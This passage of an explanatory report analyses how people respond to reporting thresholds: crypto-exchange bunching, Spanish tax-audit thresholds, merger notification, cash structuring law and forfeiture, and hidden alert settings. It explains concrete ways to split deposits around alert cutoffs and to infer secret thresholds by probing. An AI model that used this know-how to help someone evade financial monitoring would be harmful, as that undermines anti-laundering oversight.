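In the placebo tests, some exchanges had more trades just below 500 than the fitted curve predicted, even though no rule applied there, so an excess alone doesn't prove avoidance. Nershi attributes it to the larger number of small trades at those exchanges. That seems reasonable, but it also means the fitted curve can be wrong by enough to produce a significant result. The comparison at 1,000 is more convincing because the number stays the same and only the law differs. To explain that result, an error in the curve would have to occur only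 at exchanges with a threshold.

Fluctuating prices help rule out another explanation, that people like to sell round quantities of cryptocurrency. A tenth of a Bitcoin might be worth $950 one afternoon, but its value changes by the minute and differs between exchanges, so over two months such sales would not keep falling just below $1,000.

Nershi's draft describes Extstock, a British exchange that applied its threshold in euros even when customers sold Ethereum for dollars. Sales in euros piled up just below €1,000, while sales in dollars piled up around $1,115, just below what €1,000 was worth on average at the time. Because $1,115 is not a round number, a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the pile-up there. Trades of Ethereum for Bitcoin did not require screening, and they showed no pile-up below the equivalent of €1,000.

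### How large the pile-up was

Nershi illustrates the method with two exchanges. Coinmetro, in Estonia, screened customers above the threshold, and its Bitcoin sales for euros had a *b* of 58.80 with a standard error of 8.36. Binance US, which screened everyone, had a *b* of 0.04 with a standard error of 1.96. Coinmetro's excess is seven standard errors above zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Binance US estimate is too imprecise to rule out a *b* of 2 or 3, and the evidence that such exchanges show no bunching comes mainly from the pooled results.

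Coinmetro had about 6.9 times as many trades as predicted in the ten-bin window below the threshold, an excess of about 5.9 times the predicted number. The article says there were nearly 59 times more trades than predicted, but this appears to be a misreading of *b*. The article's formula for *b* divides the excess by the average predicted count of one bin.

The same correction applies to the pooled results, which the article describes as two to three times more trades than expected for most currencies and eight times more for Bitcoin sold for yen. Dividing them by ten gives an excess of roughly 20 to 30 percent in most cases and 80 percent for Bitcoin sold for yen. Nershi interprets the estimates in the earlier draft the same way.

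The correction doesn't affect whether the results are statistically significant, but it changes what they imply about how customers behave. An eightfold increase would mean that nearly everyone trading just below 1,000 was there because of the rule. With an excess of 25 percent, the rule accounts for only one trade in five. Coinmetro was an extreme case.

Even a modest percentage can involve a lot of money. Nershi estimated that the excess Bitcoin trades were worth between $8.6 million and $246.8 million over the two months, depending on which currency the exchange used for its threshold. For Ethereum, the range was $3.2 million to $35.4 million.

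She also concludes that the exchanges were failing in their duty to look for risks on their own initiative, which is separate from their duty to screen large trades. FATF guidance lists transactions structured to avoid reporting among these risks, and she argues that the pile-up would not have lasted if exchanges had acted on this. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a public trade record contains only the time, amount and price, not whether the exchange later questioned the customer. Two months is also a short time for customers to learn that staying below the threshold no longer works. She proposes screening some trades at random.

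### A new threshold in the British Virgin Islands

A comparison between countries can mislead if their customers differ in some other way. On 10 July 2020 the financial regulator of the British Virgin Islands told exchanges to start screening customers who trade $1,000 or more, which let Nershi compare the same exchanges before and after the rule.

She used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change at unregulated exchanges from the change at the islands' exchanges over the same period. If a jump in the price of Bitcoin altered the size of trades everywhere, the subtraction should remove most of that effect. She measured each $10 bin's share of the day's trades within a $500 range around the threshold. The range has 50 bins, so an average bin holds 2 percent of the trades.

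After the announcement, the share of Bitcoin trades in the bin just below $1,000 rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to the unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum the increase was 3.4 points. Across the five bins below the threshold, the average increase per bin was 1.8 points for Bitcoin and 1.1 for Ethereum. The Bitcoin increase totals 9 points, so most of the extra trades seem to have been within $10 of the line. These customers were evidently less cautious than the one in the draft who chooses $950 to avoid attention. There was no significant change just below $500 or $1,500.

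Nershi says these results are not definitive, and three limitations support her caution. The comparison includes only two exchanges in the islands. She doesn't know when they began to screen customers, because the regulator's guidance set no timetable. Her data start on 1 July, nine days before the announcement, which is too short a period to check whether trading at the two groups of exchanges had been moving in parallel.

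Bitcoin trades in the islands were already piling up below $1,000 before 10 July. Nershi suggests that customers may have anticipated the rule, but the early excess could equally mean that something else made those amounts attractive. The Ethereum result is easier to attribute to the rule because there was no significant excess beforehand.

### Spanish firms below €6 million

Since 1995 the Spanish tax authority has had a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. Firms on either side of this threshold face the same tax rates and fill in the same forms, and the same computer system checks their returns for inconsistencies. But the special unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and they are on average better qualified and more experienced. A firm that reports €5.9 million is therefore less likely to have a skilled auditor examine its accounts closely.

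Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms deliberately keep their reported revenue below this threshold. The working paper behind the article, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), uses the accounts of 285,570 firms that reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. The threshold stayed the same throughout, while growth in the economy and in prices more than tripled the number of firms above it, from 11,107 to 34,923. The American cash threshold also came to cover many more cases without any decision to expand it.

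A firm that hides some of its sales still counts as one firm, so each extra firm below the threshold should match one missing above it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used this to choose their window. They fixed its lower end at €5.7 million and moved its upper end further above the threshold, refitting the curve each time, until the missing firms roughly balanced the extra ones, at about €6.53 million. The procedure would not suit cryptocurrency trades, because traders can split one large trade into several small ones.

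They estimated that firms within reach of the threshold reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 percent. This average includes firms that did not react at all. The estimates imply that about two thirds of the expected number of firms still reported revenue between €6 million and €6.1 million. Hiding revenue may have been too difficult for these firms, or their owners may have been honest or not much worried about the auditors. Among firms that did react, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000.

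Revenue could pile up below the threshold because firms turned customers away or because they hid sales, and revenue figures alone don't show which. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez therefore examined firms' reported spending. Spending on materials, as a share of revenue, drops sharply as revenue crosses the threshold, while wages as a share of revenue rise. If firms had only produced less to stay below €6 million, both shares should have risen. The pattern suggests that some firms below the threshold exaggerate their purchases and pay some wages off the books, both of which reduce tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez don't claim that these patterns establish cause and effect, but they do reject the idea that the firms had only cut production.

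The response also varied by industry. In sectors such as metal manufacturing and transport, which sell less than a tenth of their output to consumers, the average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels, which make more than 80 percent of their sales to consumers, it was only €60,000 to €70,000. The likely reason is that business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, so an auditor can compare their accounts with the seller's, whereas consumers who pay cash have no reason to keep receipts.

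This finding makes bunching harder to interpret as a measure of wrongdoing. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez acknowledge that restaurants may well hide more revenue than metal manufacturers do. Restaurants still bunch less, because even a skilled auditor would have trouble finding the missing sales. The size of the pile-up depends on how much firms fear the extra monitoring, and therefore on whether the monitor can find anything.

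Firms do seem to fear it. Spain also offered small firms a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points lower, with a revenue limit that rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period, but there was no sign of bunching below that limit. The main result held up well under different windows and curve shapes, with the estimated average response staying between €89,000 and €108,000. These checks address at least some of the uncertainty that a bootstrapped error leaves out.

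### US mergers after the threshold moved

American companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities, so that officials can object before the companies combine. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 exempts smaller deals. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption assumes small deals are unlikely to harm competition. If that is right, the exemption saves money and avoids delay. The assumption is doubtful in markets made up of many local or specialized segments, where a cheap acquisition can remove a firm's main rival.

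An amendment in 2001 raised the merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, so mergers between those amounts no longer needed advance notice, according to Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied the effects with a difference-in-differences design. Investigations of these deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny.

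Bunching estimation could have missed much of this. If enough buyers who would have paid $51 million negotiated the price down to $49 million, deals would pile up just below $50 million. But many of the additional mergers may be deals that companies would not have attempted if they had needed to notify the authorities. These could be worth $20 million as easily as $49 million, and if they are spread across the whole exempt range, they create no sharp excess near the threshold. A researcher can detect them only by comparing periods or groups with different thresholds.

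This matters for proposals to raise other thresholds. The earlier estimate of how many reports a $30,000 cash threshold would remove assumes that people would keep making the same deposits. Wollmann's results suggest that people may start to do more of whatever no longer has to be reported. How much more would depend on the activity, since companies considering a merger have lawyers who know what the law requires, while many people with $15,000 in cash have never thought about the reporting rule.

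Stapp objected that the study shows more mergers between competitors but does not show that they harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The objection is fair, because a merger between rivals can lower their costs, and the authorities might have approved many of the deals if they had reviewed them. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann later examined acquisitions of dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. He starts from the idea that "governments can't block what they don't see", and argues that some mergers the authorities would have stopped go ahead only because they are exempt. By the time he summarized that study, the lowest notification threshold had reached $134 million.

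### Who moved, and why

Bunching estimation can estimate how many extra cases fall below a threshold, but it cannot identify which ones they are. In the invented example at the start of this section, 200 of the 700 trades between $900 and $1,000 were extra. An investigator who chose one of the 700 at random would have less than a one in three chance of finding a trade that was there because of the threshold. At Coinmetro, the chance would have been about 85 percent by the corrected reading of *b*, so about one trade in seven would still have had nothing to do with the rule.

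In the draft, Nershi accepts that some customers who responded to the rule simply value their privacy, but argues that most people would not bother to avoid screening unless they had something to hide. Screening is free and quick, and customers can trade any amount afterwards. Avoiding it can also be fiddly when the exchange applies its threshold in a different currency.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the draft also assumes, in justifying its method, that customers can reduce a trade to below the threshold with almost no effort. If so, a mild dislike of sending identity documents to an internet company would be enough to make someone trade $990 instead of $1,010. A customer who only ever wants to sell $1,010 worth of Bitcoin has little use for permission to trade larger amounts later. The published article is more careful on this point and says that the method cannot attribute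 any individual trade to crime.

Shading is also difficult to tell from splitting in the exchange data. A trade of $950 might come from someone who gave up on selling the other $70, or it might be one of thirty that the same person made that week. The public records do not identify customers, so the two look alike. The Spanish data do identify firms, but Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez note anecdotal evidence that owners divide a business into several legal entities, each below €6 million, which would appear in the accounts as separate small firms.

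The method is most likely to miss people who split their money into much smaller parts. Suppose the 200 extra trades in the example averaged $950, for a total of $190,000. If the same customers had used random amounts spread evenly between zero and $900, they would have needed about 420 trades. This would have added only nine or ten trades to the roughly 100 ordinary ones in each $20 bin, and the curve would have absorbed most of the increase because the increase had no sharp edge. The estimate of *b* would have been close to zero, even though the same amount of money had escaped screening.

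A low *b* is therefore reassuring only when small transactions are inconvenient to make, as cash deposits are. When they are easy to make, the monitor has to add up each customer's transactions over time.

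## Rules behind the line: adding up, pattern alerts and the offence of structuring

A monitor can counter splitting by adding the parts back together. US banks must combine some cash transactions and compare the total with the $10,000 threshold, and they also use software to look for suspicious patterns of smaller amounts. Structuring is also a crime, whatever the amounts.

### Adding up one day's cash

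The Treasury introduced aggregation in 1987 to deal with customers who split their cash to avoid a report, according to GAO. The daily total for each person includes cash that the bank knows others brought in for him, and under eCFR's *Aggregation* it covers all of the bank's domestic branches. Deposits of $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon therefore count as one $11,000 deposit, whether a shop owner makes them himself or sends two employees. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so it does not have to report a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day.

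Whether a bank must add transactions together depends a good deal on what it knows. In one ruling, FinCEN considered a customer who took cash to two agents of the same money transmitter on one day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, and the duty to report depends on what the institution as a whole knows. FinCEN has also ruled that a shared owner is not enough reason to combine the cash transactions of separately incorporated businesses. Other facts matter too, and later FinCEN guidance refers to an owner who regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses.

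The man with $27,000 avoids the rule by making his three deposits on different days, or on the same day at three banks. Helpers who deposit the money into their own accounts may also avoid it, because the bank has no reason to connect them.

The rule still catches people who don't know how it works. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reviews documents from 235 structuring investigations. In 87 of them (37 percent), someone split a cash deposit within a single day, and the bank added up the parts and filed a report anyway. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring". The depositors generally didn't know the bank had reported them.

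Adding up transactions takes banks more work than comparing each one with the threshold. When a stranger deposits $600 in cash into a company's account in the morning, the teller can't know whether he will return with $9,500 in the afternoon. Some banks told GAO that they therefore identify everyone who brings in cash, while others start at $500. Three large banks read the rules differently and do not collect identifying details below $10,000. The resulting reports can also be unwieldy. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and officials at two federal agencies said that large combined reports may put unrelated transactions together, making the money hard to trace. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

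### One day or thirty

The most direct way to catch deposits split across days is to add up transactions over a longer period. With a rolling thirty-day window, a bank would add each new deposit to everything the customer had deposited in the previous 29 days. The table compares this with the one-day window for five hypothetical customers.

| Cash deposits | Largest one-day total | Largest thirty-day total |
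|---|---|---|
| $10,500 once | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| $9,000 on days 1, 3 and 5 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| $9,000 on days 1, 31 and 61 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $9,000 on each of ten business days in a row | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| $1,200 on each of the month's 21 business days (a café) | $1,200 | $25,200 |

With a $10,000 threshold and a one-day window, the bank reports only the customer who deposits $10,500. If the window is thirty days, it reports everyone except the customer who waits a month between deposits. That includes the café, whose total passes $10,000 on the ninth business day and stays above it as long as business is normal.

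Raising the threshold to $30,000 would spare the café, but the bank would also miss the man who deposits $27,000 in a week. Only a threshold between $25,200 and $27,000 would separate the two, and it would still flag a slightly busier café. The total over a month is a better measure of how much cash a customer handles than of whether he is avoiding anything.

The longer window does make splitting much slower. Someone who stays within the one-day rule can deposit $10,000 on each of 21 business days, or $210,000 a month, at a single bank. A thirty-day window with the same threshold would limit him to $10,000. To keep depositing $210,000 a month, he would need accounts at 21 banks, or 21 people depositing for him at one bank that could not link them. Aggregation over time therefore depends on the monitor's ability to tell who is behind each account. It would work better if banks pooled their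 records, but everyone in those records would lose some privacy.

### Alerts for repeated amounts near the line

A bank can use a multi-day total to alert its staff without filing a currency report on every café. It needs some such check anyway, because FinCEN, in its 2005 letter on structuring, told institutions to design their programmes to detect deposits split across several days as well as within one day, even though only same-day deposits must be added up for a currency report.

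Besides checking totals, software can look for repeated deposits just below the threshold. Ruehsen and Murphy write in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) that this is easy to program and that structuring is easy to spot. They write that banks' algorithms pick up the amount and frequency of deposits at different branches, along with other signs, and that compliance staff regard the resulting reports as something of a nuisance.

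A hypothetical alert might flag any customer who makes three or more cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within 14 days. It would catch the man who deposits $9,000 three times in a week. But the alert has three cutoffs, and he can avoid it by staying outside any one of them. He could make four deposits of $6,750, which adds one trip to the bank at an assumed cost of $40, as before. He could also make two deposits of $9,000 and wait until the 14 days are over to make the third, which takes longer but adds no expense.

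The bank could lower the bottom of the range to $6,000. That would catch the four smaller deposits until he switched to five of $5,400, but it would also flag every shop that takes $6,000 to $8,000 a day. Each added alert makes splitting only a little harder for someone who knows the settings. An alert is more useful to the bank if customers don't know its settings, and the government takes the same view of its own methods. When TIGTA published its audit, it blacked out the passages on how investigators used transaction patterns, marking them as information that could help people get around the law.

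The alert also flags ordinary businesses. A petrol station that takes between $8,200 and $9,700 a day will trigger it every week, even if no one there has heard of the reporting rule. Suppose that, of every 1,000 business customers, 10 legitimately have takings in this range and another 1 is structuring. Even if the alert catches every customer who is structuring, ten of every eleven alerts will concern ordinary businesses. Some people also deliberately keep deposits below $10,000 for reasons unrelated to the report. TIGTA found owners whose insurance policies limited how much cash they could handle, and a $10,000 insurance limit would produce the same pattern as the reporting threshold.

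FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators addressed this problem in guidance of 9 October 2025, which says that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report on amounts near $10,000 unless it has reason to suspect evasion. Under the guidance, banks also need not document a decision not to file, or carry out a separate review after a report to see whether the activity has continued. Many had understood an old FinCEN suggestion about reporting every 90 days as an obligation.

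The guidance did not change the law, and banks may still use suitable automated alerts. It mainly reduces the work of dismissing a false alert. If an employee has to write a memorandum explaining why the petrol station is harmless, filing a report may be easier. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, called the time and money spent on reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. But without a written reason, an examiner will find it harder to tell a sensible dismissal from a careless one.

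### Why Congress made purpose a crime

The guidance requires banks to consider purpose because the offence depends on purpose. Before 1986, people who split cash to avoid reports had a good defence, because the customer had no duty to report and the bank had received no deposit large enough to report. *Structuring*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, recounts that several federal appeals courts did not consider such schemes a crime, which made it difficult to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way. In October 1986, Congress made it illegal to structure a transaction, to cause a bank not to file a required report, or to cause it to file a false one, if the purpose was to evade the reporting requirement.

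The offence of structuring depends on the depositor's purpose, so choosing a smaller amount doesn't avoid it. If banks report deposits above $10,000, people can deposit $9,900, and if an alert starts at $8,000, they can deposit $7,900. But either deposit is an offence if the depositor chose the amount to avoid a report. Spreading the money over more banks or more days for the same purpose is also an offence.

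A numerical rule can also reach further when someone is trying to evade it. Travellers must report more than $10,000 in cash that they take into or out of the country, and the total normally covers one calendar day. Under the regulations reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1010*, the total covers "one or more days" if the person spread the money out to evade the requirement. Counting a single day keeps the rule simple for ordinary travellers, but someone who carries $9,000 across the border every morning to avoid the form can't rely on that limit.

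In the earlier model of splitting, the offence works by raising the expected penalty. Suppose avoiding a report is worth $2,000 to the man with $27,000, and his two extra trips cost $80. An expected penalty above $1,920 will deter him. If the government can confiscate the whole $27,000, about a 1 in 14 chance of confiscation is enough, even without a fine or prison. The law forbids splits of every size equally, so making smaller deposits doesn't change what he would lose, but it does make him harder for investigators to notice.

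### What the government has to prove

A prosecutor must show that the person structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and intended to prevent such a report. Bank records can prove the structuring but only suggest the knowledge and intent. For several months in 1994, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) also required the government to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal.

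Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque from a bank without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Banks must also report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each, and returned to pay off $76,000, the value of eight such cheques. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, learned that this would require a report, and cancelled the purchase.

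Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was a crime and that the law punished only people who broke it "willfully". The Court agreed by five votes to four and overturned his conviction. Writing for the majority, Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the 1986 offence already required a purpose to evade, so the word "willfully", which appeared in a separate section on penalties, would add nothing unless it meant knowing that structuring was illegal.

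The majority also rejected the government's argument that structuring is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it must have a guilty mind. It gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks reports of larger deposits would make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear that a report would lead to a burglary, or want to hide money from a former spouse. An old precedent also allowed splitting a payment to stay below a threshold. An 1862 law put a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, and in 1873 the Court said a man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques was within his rights.

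The four dissenting judges thought the majority had confused ignorance of the reporting requirement with ignorance that evading it was a crime. In their view, someone convicted of structuring knows that large cash transactions must be reported and has deliberately avoided a report, so he can hardly complain that the law surprised him. Ignorance of the law is not normally a defence, and nearly all the appeals courts had read this offence as the dissenters did. The dissenters warned that the decision would make most structuring prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a person's behaviour.

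After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Courts also applied the decision to past convictions, which led to many petitions. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, the government has had to prove only that the person acted to evade the reporting requirement.

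The change made the offence easier to prove, but it also means that the owner in one of the Court's examples, who banks $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of an audit, now commits a felony, as the government conceded she would under its reading of the law. She may know about the $10,000 rule without knowing that it is illegal to avoid it. In 1988 the Treasury proposed making banks tell their cash customers about the offence, but it withdrew the proposal a year later. People can at least look up the numerical threshold, but under the purpose test they can break the law by acting on what they find.

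### Seizures from people with lawful money

The government can confiscate structured money through civil forfeiture, a procedure against the property that does not require criminal charges against the owner. Investigators obtain a warrant by showing a judge probable cause that someone structured the money. If the owner contests the seizure, the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. From fiscal year 2012 to 2015, the IRS used this procedure to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 investigations where structuring was the main basis for the seizure.

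TIGTA drew a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in its data for 2012 to 2014. It excluded five that did not qualify and 23 with sealed or insufficient records. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91 percent, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any crime other than the suspected structuring. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of these 252 cases. In the other 231, people forfeited a total of $17.1 million. Most of the 252 cases involved cash businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

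The problem was largely the order of events. The crime depended on purpose, but in many cases agents seized people's money because of what amounted to a pattern alert and asked about purpose afterwards. Of the 229 interviews with owners that TIGTA could review, 210 took place after the seizure. The documents supporting the seizures relied mainly on the pattern of transactions, and 89 percent of them listed amounts between $9,000 and $10,000. In 40 percent, investigators had interviewed bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash when the amount went over $10,000, but only 3 percent contained evidence from an interview with the owner.

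This sequence mattered because the owners' answers varied. In 59 of the 229 interviews, about a quarter, the owner did not know that any form was required above $10,000. If that was true, they had not committed the offence. In 54 cases owners gave an explanation that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as the insurance restrictions, but in 43 of these there was no evidence that agents had taken it into account. Others said that a friend or someone at the bank had told them to stay under $10,000. Only one owner in the 252 cases reached a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

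In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62 percent, the owner knew about the form and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose, so the audit does not show that most of these people were innocent of structuring. Some of the money that TIGTA counted as legal may also have had a criminal source that nobody looked for, because some federal prosecutors encouraged quick seizures and settlements so that agents could move on to other investigations. Still, structuring in this sample was a poor guide to the crimes the reporting system exists to detect. Agents established an illegal source, other illegal activity or a tax violation in only 47 of the 278 cases, or 17 percent, even though they had thought these cases worth pursuing.

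The IRS had changed its policy by the time of the audit. In October 2014 it said it would stop pursuing lawfully earned money in structuring cases unless there were exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the year after. In 2015 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to seize structured money before bringing criminal charges, unless they had probable cause to link it to other unlawful activity or a senior official approved the seizure.

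A later administration could have reversed these policies, so some members of Congress wanted them in law. Money Laundering Watch (2017) reported that they reintroduced a bill to limit IRS forfeitures for structuring alone in April 2017, days after the audit appeared. Congress enacted the limits in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring is still a crime even when the money is lawful, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime.

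### The government's defence

Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigations, replied to the audit that his agents had never broken the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. His letter appears in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the law as it stood, but TIGTA criticised the IRS for using its forfeiture programme mostly on people who didn't run criminal enterprises, when the IRS described the programme's purpose as disrupting such enterprises.

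In *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018), the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division gave Congress a fuller defence of the structuring law. He argued that every successful split deprives investigators of a report, and that criminals and terrorists often use structuring to hide their money. If the law applied only to dirty money, he said, the government would have to prove where the cash came from before it could act, without the report meant to help it find out. He also stressed that depositing $9,000 is a crime only if the person intends to evade the report, and that a judge must find probable cause of this before any seizure.

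The requirement to prove intent protects defendants at trial. It protected people less well at the seizure stage, because the judge rarely had the owner's explanation for the pattern of deposits.

Cronan's department had also reviewed 256 petitions from people who wanted their money back. It granted 41, returning $1.9 million, and denied 215, keeping $22.2 million. He said the reasons for denial included criminal convictions, evidence of drug crimes, fraud or tax offences, and further structuring after the seizure. The high denial rate does not necessarily contradict TIGTA's 91 percent, because the two reviews applied different tests and covered different groups of cases. The department presumed that each forfeiture was valid, and a person who had structured lawful money did not count as an innocent owner and could only ask for leniency. The petitions it reviewed went back to 2009. Cronan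 did not say how many petitions failed for each reason, so his figures don't show how many of the owners were involved in other crimes.

### A test based on what the buyer knew

A rule can define a forbidden split by what the buyer knew as well as by the buyer's purpose. US government employees can use purchase cards for small purchases, up to a fixed limit, without the usual procurement procedures. The Army's rule on *Split Purchases* forbids breaking up a "known requirement" to stay within that limit. A known requirement is the total quantity and price the cardholder knows about at the time of purchase.

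The rule gives the example of a cardholder who receives a request for $6,000 of goods on a Monday and orders them. On Wednesday the same office asks for another $5,000 of goods, and he orders them from the same seller. This is not a split, because he didn't know about the second request when he placed the first order. With a limit of $10,000, the two orders would have been a split if he had known on Monday that the office needed $11,000 of goods, even if he had used different sellers. The rule also covers colleagues under the same supervisor who divide a known need between their cards, and services whose monthly cost is below the limit but whose yearly total is known to exceed it.

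The Army still describes a split as intentional, but most cases depend on what the cardholder knew. That is easier to prove than motive, which leaves few records, because an auditor can compare the date and price of a request for goods with the orders. The test also gives employees clearer warning, since they can stay within the rule by adding up all the requests on their desk before buying. It may suit software that makes purchases as well, because a program's instructions are easier to establish than its purpose.

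A test of this kind would separate some of the earlier cash examples quite well. Ratzlaf had $100,000 in hand when he bought his first cheque for $9,500, so he was splitting a known total. The car seller who banked each instalment as it arrived was not doing that, and neither was a shop owner who took in $9,500 every few days and banked it each time, even if she was glad to avoid a report. But a bank rarely knows how much cash a customer has at home, while an employer can read its own purchase requests.

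The known-total test also has a gap. An office that needs $11,000 of goods can send the cardholder a request for part of them on Monday and hold back the rest until Wednesday. The cardholder then places two permissible orders without knowing that the purchase was split. An auditor would have to look at what the office, and perhaps its manager, knew before the total came to light.

### Where the cash goes instead

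Even a perfect ban on splitting would not stop people from depositing criminal cash, because some can deposit it openly. A restaurant owner who takes $5,000 from customers in a day can add $7,000 of drug money and bank $12,000. The bank files a currency report, but the deposit looks like ordinary restaurant takings. If the bank has exempted the restaurant from reporting, it files no report.

Ruehsen and Murphy argue that this method, called commingling, is harder to detect than structuring, so criminals prefer it when they can use it. Structuring takes time, money and trusted helpers, and banks are good at spotting it. To test the idea, they looked at the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 closed restaurants, concert venues and similar businesses. If criminals had been mixing cash into the takings of these businesses, they would need another way to deposit it, and more of them should turn to structuring.

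In ten years of monthly figures on suspicious activity reports related to structuring, reports from banks began to rise in April 2020. A statistical method for finding when an average shifts placed the change in August for banks and in June for money services businesses. Banks filed 53 percent more structuring reports a year in 2021 to 2023 than in 2014 to 2019, though the 2023 figure is partly projected.

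The timing fits the explanation, but other things changed too. The figures count reports, not criminals or money, so they may have risen partly because banks became more alert. Ruehsen and Murphy doubt that better detection alone could account for such a large increase. Inflation could also have contributed, because prices rose quickly in 2021 and 2022, which would have brought more shops' daily takings close to $10,000. Banks' reports also stayed high after most businesses had reopened, which the explanation doesn't easily account for. Ruehsen and Murphy suggest that some businesses never reopened and that others took more electronic payments, which left less legitimate cash to hide criminal cash in. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require a comparison group that the closures didn't affect.

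If they are right, pressure on structuring should also work in the other direction and make cash businesses more useful to launderers. This matters for a proposal to exempt more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants and petrol stations, from currency reports. Officials from three federal law enforcement agencies told GAO that they supported the idea. It would spare banks many reports that nobody reads, but a launderer who owned or could pay one of these businesses could deposit large sums without splitting them and without a report.

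## Hidden thresholds and how they are found out

The $10,000 cash threshold is public because a federal regulation sets it. But a bank chooses the settings for its own alerts and has no duty to tell customers what they are. Economists and computer scientists have studied how people respond to a fixed threshold, or a whole scoring formula, that they cannot see.

### Guessing where the line is

Suppose a bank's software alerts staff to any cash deposit above a hidden threshold. The man with $27,000 knows only that the threshold is between $3,000 and $10,000, and considers every value in that range equally likely. Each extra trip to the bank still costs him $40, and the example leaves out the expected penalty. He can no longer count on three deposits of $9,000 to avoid an alert, and has to weigh the lower risk of smaller deposits against the cost of extra trips.

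| Number of deposits | Amount of each | Chance of avoiding an alert | Cost of extra trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | 14% | $80 |
| 4 | $6,750 | 46% | $120 |
| 6 | $4,500 | 79% | $200 |
| 9 | $3,000 | 100% | $320 |

If avoiding an alert is worth $2,000 to him, he does best with nine deposits. If it is worth $400, he does best with six and accepts about a one in five chance of an alert. If it is worth only $200, no split is worth the trips, so he deposits the money all at once. With a known threshold of $10,000, he would have split the money in all three cases.

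The hidden threshold therefore deters people with weak motives and makes others leave a wider margin. Because they choose different margins, their deposits no longer cluster at one amount, and bunching estimation would find little. A determined customer still evades the threshold, but doing so costs him an extra $240 and gives the staff nine chances to notice him instead of three.

These effects require substantial uncertainty about the threshold. If the man knew it was between $9,000 and $10,000, three deposits of $9,000 would still be safe.

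### How the number gets out

The bank's compliance staff, the software supplier and the examiners who check the system all have to know an alert's settings, and any of them could tell a customer. A fixed threshold is the same for everyone, so one leak can help every customer until the bank changes the setting. Some owners in TIGTA's audit reported that bank employees had advised them to stay under $10,000, and such employees could pass on a secret threshold just as easily.

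People can also work out a hidden rule from its results. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) repeats a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he understood the pattern, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a campaign in Germany that asked people to donate their credit data to help reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the main credit-scoring company there.

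Probing means trying different values and watching the monitor's response, and it can reveal a hidden threshold in few attempts. If the threshold could be any of 1,000 values, about ten yes-or-no answers are enough in principle, because ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Nine can distinguish only 512, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than ten. For *N* possible values, the minimum is log₂ *N*, rounded up. A million values would need only twenty answers, so a wider range or a more precise threshold adds very little protection.

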